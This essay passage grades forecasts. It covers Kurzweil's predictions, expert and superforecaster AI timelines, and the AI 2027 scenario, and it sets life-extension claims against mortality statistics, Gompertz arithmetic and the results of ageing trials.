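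*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes calibration and resolution as two components of the score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 30% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but one who said 90% for the three that happened and 10% for the other seven scores a better 0.01.

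One terrible score doesn't prove that a forecaster was foolish, because about one in fifty events with a true chance of 2% should happen.

### Kurzweil's record for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's best-known list of predictions comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. The list has dates but no probabilities, so a grader can only count hits and misses. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) divided the part about 2009 into 147 predictions and judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gives a success rate of 86%, which he was still citing in an interview with Fortune (2017). When the interviewer asked for a miss, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

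The 12 "essentially correct" predictions were ones Kurzweil expected to come true within a year or two. For example, he had predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second, and IBM was building one for 2012. He argued that his predictions were for decades rather than single years, and that his critics had said he was off by decades or centuries, not by a few years. His argument is a good reply to critics who said the predictions would never come true, but it doesn't make the late ones correct.

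He also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people wore iPods on their blouses and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and added that chips were starting to contain several processors each. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticized his predictions as hard to score.

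For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had nine volunteers rate 172 statements about 2009 from a book by Ray Kurzweil on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019 from the same book.

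| Graders | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

Graders disagree partly because they divide the text into predictions differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A grader who counts this as two predictions finds one miss and one very easy hit, while a grader who counts it as one finds only a miss. One reader, who gave credit only when every part of a prediction came true, put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%.

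The rest of the difference between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' comes from vague wording and from what graders know. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that Kurzweil called a technology "common" once it was on sale, regardless of its price or how many people bought it. Another pointed out that volunteers may not have heard of the newest products, while Kurzweil may think products are more widespread than they are. The volunteers' figures still deserve more trust than his, because he was grading his own predictions and using them to sell books.

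Even a correct percentage would be hard to interpret, because nobody collected rival forecasts in 1999 to compare with his. Armstrong thought 30% was much better than chance for statements this specific. But volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019, which many people could have predicted. They gave their second-highest rating to a more impressive statement, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

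The volunteers unanimously rejected five statements about 2019, all about virtual reality or simulated presence. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. Kurzweil also expected most meetings and most teaching to be remote. Both predictions were false in 2019 and looked true in 2020 because of a pandemic rather than better technology.

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about what will happen but predicts it too early, which is little help to a planner who needs the date. The defence is also hard to refute. Many of his predictions stay true once they come true, so his score can hardly fall as long as technology keeps improving.

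His record on AI itself looks better than his record overall. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. A commenter who had graded his earlier predictions thought he overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that his forecasts about software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, held up much better.

### Human-level AI by 2029

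Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test, which he treats as the mark of human-level AI, by 2029. In the test, a judge converses with a machine and with people and tries to identify the machine. In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on the prediction and negotiated elaborate rules for the test. The bet is still open, so the prediction can't yet be scored.

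In a film Kurzweil made, an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kapor wins the bet, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that after such a near miss, his vision of the future would still have been "essentially correct".

Most experts expect human-level AI later than 2029. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that most of the panel's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert said 80%. Assuming it happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2029 must be much lower. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

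The panel's definition of AGI is harder to meet than the conversational test in Kurzweil's bet, so a machine could pass that test years before it qualified as AGI. The definition requires a system to outperform nine in ten human professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's entire human research staff. Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore lies between the forecasts of two groups that have published their records. Human-level AI would arrive in 2039 if he were ten years early again, or in 2059 if it took twice as long as he said in 1999.

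### Ninety-five predictions and the Maes–Garreau law

His date was typical of public predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dates for human-level AI from 257 AI predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. The median was 2030, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Two forecasters' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make present work seem important, but they won't be proved wrong soon.

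Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Research on expert judgement finds that people become good at a task when they quickly learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may wait decades to find out. They also thought that people can schedule work that needs only money and effort much better than work that needs new ideas, such as solving famous open problems in mathematics.

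Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet column they used to separate the groups recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. No column recorded whether the person was an expert, so Kurzweil, Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

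When Armstrong regrouped the people by profession, he found that the groups' predictions differed. About 54% of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The corrected data still show a preference for dates about two decades away, though a weaker one, and they no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

The same data made it possible to test the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict a technological breakthrough will arrive just within their own lifetimes. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and noticed that each had chosen a date close to his own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, a magazine editor, later named the law after her and the writer Joel Garreau. If it holds, forecasts of the Singularity may reflect fear of death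 more than knowledge of computers.

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall in that window.

AI Impacts later removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions, and found almost no correlation between a person's age and the predicted time to AI (r = −0.017). If people chose dates within their own lifetimes, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a 70-year-old would have to choose a much nearer date than a 30-year-old. So the law seems to be false as a general rule. It may still describe some individuals, such as Kurzweil, who will be 81 in 2029, the year he predicted for human-level AI.

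### Forecasters who expected too little

Early AI researchers were often much too optimistic, but since 2021 forecasters have usually underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a contest from 2021 to 2023 to forecast AI performance on standard tests, including MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI improved by an amount forecasters had considered very unlikely, and that the superforecasters hired for the contest were furthest off. A year later, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

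The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group assigned to what AI achieved, and the Brier score each probability would earn as a forecast on a yes-or-no question. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

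| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

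Superforecasters averaged 0.82 and experts averaged 0.58. Answering 50% every time, which takes no knowledge of AI, would have scored 0.25.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Assuming that all technology was accelerating would have made these errors worse. Kurzweil might reply that his law of accelerating returns covers only information technologies, and that distinction would have helped him on these questions.

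Over all 38 questions, superforecasters, who had outstanding forecasting records, were about as accurate as experts. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

The same pattern continued on the LEAP panel, which began in the summer of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own as a panel member, with results over eighteen months. He was more optimistic than most of the panel and expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast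 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, which would mean a Brier score of 0.86.

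Todd gave two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged test scores, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives a forecast of 10% three years later, while continued doubling gives 32%. De Grey had this kind of mistake in mind when he said the Singularity was useful practice in thinking about nonlinear change.

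Forecasts can become outdated within weeks. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

Superforecasters seem to be learning. Between the first and eighth rounds of the panel, they raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median forecast for when AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon is now 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. AI has also caught up with good human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference in performance between ten professionals and a team of the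 ten best AI forecasting systems.

### A scenario built on an intelligence explosion

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent forecast in the Singularity tradition. It is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then its own research, until superintelligence emerges by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time and gave it two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which people slow down. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that readers could check.

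The 2027 in the title was the forecasters' single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, each later year a smaller chance, and the years before 2031 only half of the total probability. That person should not be surprised if the predicted event doesn't happen in 2027, although most readers would call the forecast a failure.

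Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move the end date to late 2028. They graded their own work, but Todd, who did not write the scenario, considered it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

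Some of the scenario's predictions were close. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a test of repairing software in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the best model had reached 80% in August and 82% by the end of September. But this prediction looked only a few months ahead, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the predictions for 2027. The revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

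The AI Futures Project conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because it made the estimate before a METR study found that AI slowed some programmers down. This error is more serious than a wrong forecast of a test score, since the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

The group has changed its dates in both directions. It forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the dates slightly and admitted "huge weaknesses" in their earlier method,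 because nobody knew what time horizon a fully automated programmer would need.

The November update returned to 2027. It relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end of that range the lead would probably disappear.

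Such revisions are reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, and publishing them is much better than keeping quiet. They also show that the dates are very imprecise. Kokotajlo's median for one milestone moved by more than a year within about three months, so planners should treat even a careful estimate from this group as accurate to within a few years at best.

The predictions graded so far cover only the lead-up to the intelligence explosion, which the story places in 2027. Someone who thinks an explosion is impossible could have extended the same trends through 2025 and 2026 and scored just as well.

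### Whether the Singularity frame helped

People who took a Singularity seriously have mostly forecast AI capabilities since 2021 better than people who did not. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but its errors were small compared with those of the superforecasters, who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance. Altman, who described a gentle Singularity, forecast that 2026 would bring systems able to work out novel insights, and AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October. Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He thought anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well, though that allows up to three times as long as the leaders predicted.

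Optimistic predictions did worse in earlier periods. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009, and the optimists of the 1960s and 1970s were badly wrong. Someone who always expected rapid progress would have seemed badly wrong for decades and then remarkably accurate for five years. The recent record is still more relevant to today's methods, but it is short.

It also contains fewer separate tests than it seems to, because the same advances in training large language models lay behind all four AI results. The superforecasters' misses were therefore closer to one mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one cause produced every result, the joint chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities,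 which is still a bad miss.

It is also hard to compare believers in an intelligence explosion with other forecasters, because believers are more likely to work in AI. They may forecast well because they know the technology. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but their knowledge of the field could explain that even if belief in the Singularity made no difference. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI about five to sixty years sooner than other AI researchers. Some AGI researchers presumably chose the field because they already expected it to succeed.

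In the older dataset, people who volunteered predictions in public gave dates about ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with startling forecasts are keener to announce them. If thousands of people announce dates, a few will be right by luck, and readers will remember those few. A fair comparison would include everyone who held the view at the start, including those whose predictions failed.

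The choice of questions can also favour one side. Epoch AI wrote that a 2025 forecasting survey by AI Digest tracked something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. People who hold that view have thought about such questions for years, which gives them an advantage they would not have on a question about the price of hydrogen.

Much of the recent advantage probably comes from thinking of the Singularity as accelerating change, which encourages people to extend fast trends and think in doublings. Todd's errors came from failing to do both. But a forecaster can also learn those habits from a statistics course. Hardly any scored forecasts have tested the idea of an intelligence explosion, and none can test the idea of a prediction horizon, because it offers no forecast to score.

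Forecasts of AI capability are also a poor guide to social effects. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though many of them badly underestimated the technology. AI revenue has exceeded nearly every forecast, and AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most panelists had expected 4%. Neither figure measures the effect on economic output. The trustees of a pension fund would have found a correct forecast of FrontierMath scores much less useful than one of wages, investment returns or death rates.

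## Life-extension forecasts against mortality data and trials

AI forecasters could check their predictions about FrontierMath within months, but a prediction that people will live to 150 takes much longer to check. In the meantime, governments publish death rates every year, and these show whether such a forecast is on course.

### The dates and a bet

In Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an essay from about 2007, de Grey expected repair therapies to work in mice within a decade or so and in people a decade or two later (between about 2027 and 2037). He also told an actuarial magazine that escape velocity had a 50-50 chance of arriving in 20 to 25 years, but called the timeframe "extraordinarily speculative", according to Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*. His later estimates appear in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of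 Human Rejuvenation* and *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*, and in SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036*.

In 2009 Kurzweil predicted that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter with the same title as Amodei's essay, points out that this didn't happen. The chapter also quotes him as saying in 2024 that by 2029 diligent people would get back a full year of life for each year they lived. Within months, Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gave the date as 2030, and Business Today (2026) reported it as 2032.

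| Forecaster | Forecast made | Escape velocity | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey | about 2018 | about 2035 (50% chance) | 17 |
| De Grey | 2019 | 2037 | 18 |
| De Grey | 2021 | 2036 (50% chance) | 15 |
| Kurzweil | early 2024 | 2029 | 5 |
| Kurzweil | mid-2024 | 2030 | 6 |
| Kurzweil | 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

De Grey's date has hardly moved, although he has also spoken of the late 2030s. Kurzweil's has receded slightly faster than time has passed.

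The longest forecast is a wager made in 2000 between Austad, the biologist who praised ARPA-H's focus on health, and S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher who studies the limits of life expectancy. According to Newswise's *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best*, each man put $150 into a fund, and Austad's heirs win if somebody reaches 150 with a sound mind by 1 January 2150. Olshansky thinks 130 is the limit. Not counting small yearly contributions, the $300 would have to grow about 10% a year for 150 years to reach the advertised $500 million, so the prize is also a bold extrapolation. They have since doubled their stakes, and Fight Aging!'s *An Update on the Austad and Olshansky Wager on Future Life Expectancy* (2018) describes the wager as a $1 billion bet.

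### The arithmetic of dying later

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age x:

m(x) = αe^(βx)

For American men in the 2010s, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives α as about 0.000058 and β as about 0.085. Their death rate therefore doubles with about every eight years of age (ln 2/β), from roughly 2% a year at 70 to 4% at 78.

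Suppose medicine divides the death rate at every age by k. Everybody then has the death rate of somebody younger today, and lives longer by about

8 × log₂ k years.

If the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, halving it at every age adds only eight years to life expectancy. Gaining forty years would take five halvings, a 32-fold cut that would give a 110-year-old the death rate of a 70-year-old today. A shorter doubling time would require a larger cut. *The rate by which mortality increase with age is the same* gives a doubling time of six to seven years, which would require a cut of about 70-fold.

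In the formula, a treatment can lower either the level of mortality, α, or its rate of increase with age, β. *The new biology of ageing* treats a fall in β as the sign that ageing has slowed. Common diseases mostly affect α. In Swedish records of people born from 1927 to 1930, those who had survived a heart attack or developed diabetes had the death rates of people five to seven years older, but after a while their risk of death rose with age at the usual rate. Preventing these diseases would remove that five-to-seven-year difference without slowing ageing.

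Slowing ageing would add far more years. On the figures for American men, a 30-year-old man has an even chance of reaching about 82. If a treatment halves his death rate at every age, that age rises to 90. If the treatment instead halves β, the rate at which his death rate rises with age, from the age of 30, he has an even chance of reaching about 117. However, a man who starts this second treatment at 60 gains only about ten years, because his death rate is already high.

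De Grey disputes that β is a good measure of ageing. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey On Gompertz Slopes*, he argues that β is linked to lifespan across natural species, but that there is no reason to expect the same link in people who receive future treatments. For example, periodic repair could lower a patient's risk of death at each visit, with the risk climbing at the old rate in between. He is right that Gompertz's formula describes untreated bodies, but we can still use it to calculate how large the combined effect of any treatment has to be.

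### The average and the record

Average life expectancy has roughly doubled since the nineteenth century, but maximum lifespan, the greatest age anybody reaches, has barely changed in decades. Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, and nobody else with a verified birth date has come within three years of her record. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) notes that remaining life expectancy at age 100 rose by only 0.4 years worldwide between 1950 and 2023, though the figures are poor because so few people live that long.

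Much of the rise in average life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood, which does little to raise the record age. At 110, people have roughly even odds of surviving another year. If those odds never got worse, about one 110-year-old in 4,000 would reach 122, and about one in a trillion would reach 150. Even these estimates may be too high, since demographers who believe that death rates level off in extreme old age may be relying on bad records, as the title of *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* suggests.

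Austad therefore can't win his bet through luck and a larger population alone, and he has never said he could. He needs a treatment that works on very old people or keeps younger people from becoming biologically old. The bet also has an earlier checkpoint, because anyone who turns 150 by the start of 2150 must have broken Calment's record by the middle of 2122.

### Whether life expectancy is slowing down

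Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, made the classic case for continued gains. They found that women's life expectancy in whichever country led the world had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. The lead passed from New Zealand to Norway and then to Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, so a slowdown in one country could mean only that another was overtaking it. Experts had repeatedly announced limits to life expectancy, and Our World in Data calculates that these were passed an average of five years after publication. Women in New Zealand had already passed the limit of just under 65 that one expert set in 1928.

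This is a warning to anyone who announces a limit to life expectancy, but a straight-line trend only summarizes the past. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* re-examined the data and found that life expectancy rose faster while medicine was bringing infectious disease under control than it did later, when most of the progress was against heart disease.

Olshansky predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85, or 88 for women and 82 for men. In 2024, he and his colleagues tested this prediction with data from 1990 to 2019 for the eight longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains had slowed almost everywhere, with South Korea and Hong Kong as exceptions. On average, a girl born in these places had a 5.1% chance of reaching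 100 and a boy had a 1.8% chance. Even in Hong Kong, the chances were only 12.8% and 4.4%. These figures are far below the optimists' claim, repeated by Population Europe, that most children born this millennium in long-lived countries will become centenarians if progress continues.

*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* defines radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years in life expectancy per calendar year. That is much less than most people mean by the phrase and less than a third of escape velocity. UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* gives the average gain since 1990 as six and a half years. Over 29 years, that is 2.7 months a year, not far below Oeppen and Vaupel's three months, so the case for a slowdown rests on the later part of the period.

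Olshansky and his colleagues also estimated how far death rates would have to fall to add one more year of life expectancy. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, men would need a 9.5% fall to go from 82 to 83, and women a 20.3% fall to go from 88 to 89. The men's figure agrees with the doubling rule, by which a 9.5% fall adds 1.2 years. The same rule predicts that a 20.3% fall would add 2.6 years, so the women's figure is harder to explain.

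Yearly life expectancy can mislead because it combines the death rates of different generations. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead followed cohorts of people born in the same year. They used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths of women born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing country, each cohort born from 1900 to 1938 had lived 0.46 years longer than the one before. For the later cohorts, the forecast gain was between 0.22 and 0.29 years, which is 37 to 52% smaller.

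If the old trend had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Andrade and colleagues expect no cohort born up to 2000 to reach that average. At the slower rates they forecast, the pension fund's member, born in 1985, would have a life expectancy in the low 90s even in the leading country.

A test of five of the methods on women born from 1919 to 1938, whose lives were nearly over, found that some of the forecasts had been too low. Errors of that size could explain 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

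However, more than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, because so few deaths at those ages are left to prevent. In the Swiss data, people over 60 account for only 5% of the slowdown. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future improvement in mortality at every age, the average gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still below the old pace. Their forecast is strong evidence against a return to the twentieth-century trend, but it has little bearing on whether a drug for 80-year-olds could work.

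Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from data on 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019. Gains in life expectancy slowed after 2005, but much more in regions where it was low than where it was high. If a biological limit were the main cause, the regions with the highest life expectancy should have slowed first. The slowdown was concentrated at ages 55 to 74, and in some places it had ordinary causes, such as women in western Germany taking up smoking later than women elsewhere.

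In the top tenth of regions, women's yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 60 days in the 1990s to 44 in the 2010s, and men's fell from 90 to 77. Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in leading regions remarkably stable, which overstates the stability of women's gains. The regions in this group also change. Inner west London rose from 132nd to first for men in 14 years, and some of that rise may reflect who could afford to live there.

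Mortality data provide a direct test of escape velocity. As de Grey pointed out in 2004, death rates must fall fast enough to cancel their rise with age. For American men, that means a fall of about 8% a year. In the 2010s, the chance of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year. Between 55 and 74, it fell by 1.2% a year for men and 0.7% for women. Reaching escape velocity would require progress six to twelve times faster.

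In a *PLOS ONE* study described by Medical Xpress (2023), researchers applied Gompertz's formula to birth cohorts and predicted that people born after 1950 would be the first to see death substantially postponed at very old ages, even without a breakthrough. The projection depends on mathematics rather than any known biological change, and the oldest of these people are only about 76, so testing it will take roughly another thirty years of data.

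### The argument for a new kind of treatment

De Grey accepted Olshansky's data but disputed the claim in his title. He said the paper, like many earlier articles, showed that lifespans would rise by more than a decade only with fundamental breakthroughs against ageing. The paper then called such breakthroughs implausible, but De Grey objected that "No basis for such an assertion is given." Austad said the findings did not affect their bet, because he and Olshansky had always agreed that nobody would reach 150 without a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century.

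Olshansky grants most of this. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he estimates that curing every fatal disease would raise life expectancy only to about 90 if ageing stayed the same, but he also calls ageing "inherently modifiable". The two sides therefore agree about the past and about what it would take to change the future, but disagree about how likely the breakthrough is, which can't be determined from population statistics.

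A new kind of treatment has revived gains in life expectancy before. In the 1960s, many people thought progress was over because medicine had nearly eliminated deaths from infection, but better treatment of heart disease then raised life expectancy again. These gains were slower than the earlier ones, whereas escape velocity requires gains to accelerate.

A model of the body can give a rough idea of how much a breakthrough might achieve. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) first imagined people who never age, keeping the death rate of a 30-year-old in Switzerland. Half of them would live beyond 1,759 years, so de Grey's talk of 1,000-year lives is arithmetically reasonable if ageing stops completely. They then assumed that medicine could cure everything except somatic mutations, the DNA errors that build up in the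 body's cells. The median lifespan dropped to between 146 and 194 years because neurons and heart muscle cells can't easily be replaced.

They call this an upper bound, but it depends on uncertain estimates, such as how often a mutation kills a cell, and it excludes large-scale cell replacement, which is part of de Grey's programme. The estimate is a reason to doubt that drugs alone could extend life indefinitely, but it doesn't rule out Austad's forecast that someone will live to 150.

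### Results in mice and in people

Scientists can lengthen the lives of animals, but the effect tends to shrink in longer-lived species. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Mice without a working growth hormone receptor can live about 40% longer than normal. Some people in Ecuador also lack a working receptor, and although they rarely get cancer or diabetes, they don't live unusually long. Many die of accidents or alcohol, so the comparison with mice isn't perfect.

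The most reliable mouse results come from a US government programme that repeats each experiment in three laboratories. Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take, lengthened life by 9% in males and 14% in females even though treatment began at 20 months, roughly age 60 in human terms. Combining it with the diabetes drug acarbose, and starting earlier, raised median lifespan by about 30%. A European team got a similar gain in 2025 by combining rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib.

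A 30 per cent increase in human lifespan would be about 24 years, but people would gain far less if much of the benefit of rapamycin and trametinib in mice comes from preventing cancer. Both drugs slow tumours, and most laboratory mice die of cancer. Olshansky estimates that a complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to human life.

Partial reprogramming has produced the most striking headline figure, a 109% increase in median remaining life. In a small experiment, the company Rejuvenate Bio gave three of Yamanaka's proteins to 124-week-old mice, and their median remaining life rose from about 9 weeks to 18.5. Counted from birth, the treated mice lived about 7% longer.

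De Grey's own mouse milestone is overdue. Starting in 2023, his foundation gave about a thousand middle-aged mice various combinations of four treatments. It hoped to add a year to their lives, but the results fell far short. Some sellers skip mouse trials. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) quotes one of them, Joel Huizenga, as saying, "We don't work in mice. We work in billionaires." His company makes a drink that is supposed to reverse cellular ageing.

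Human testing of reprogramming is at the earliest stage. Life Biosciences' glaucoma trial is a phase 1 study, and NewLimit has not yet treated anyone. By late 2026, no trial had been large enough to show that reprogramming cures any disease, and a good result in the eye would be little evidence that treating the whole body is safe.

Researchers have tested other ageing drugs for longer, with modest results. Low-dose rapamycin did not significantly change abdominal fat, the main measure, in a year-long trial that 114 people completed, though women on the higher dose gained some muscle. In 2019, a drug that acts on the same pathway failed to prevent respiratory illness in older people. Unity's drug for arthritic knees failed the following year. Metformin did not clearly lengthen life in the American mouse programme, and the organisers of a proposed trial of the drug in 3,000 older people spent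 about a decade looking for money.

The best evidence that a drug can reduce deaths from many causes comes from outside ageing research. In a trial of the obesity drug semaglutide with more than 17,000 overweight heart patients, deaths from all causes fell by 19% in a little over three years. If everyone could get that benefit for life, it would add about 2.4 years of life under the doubling rule.

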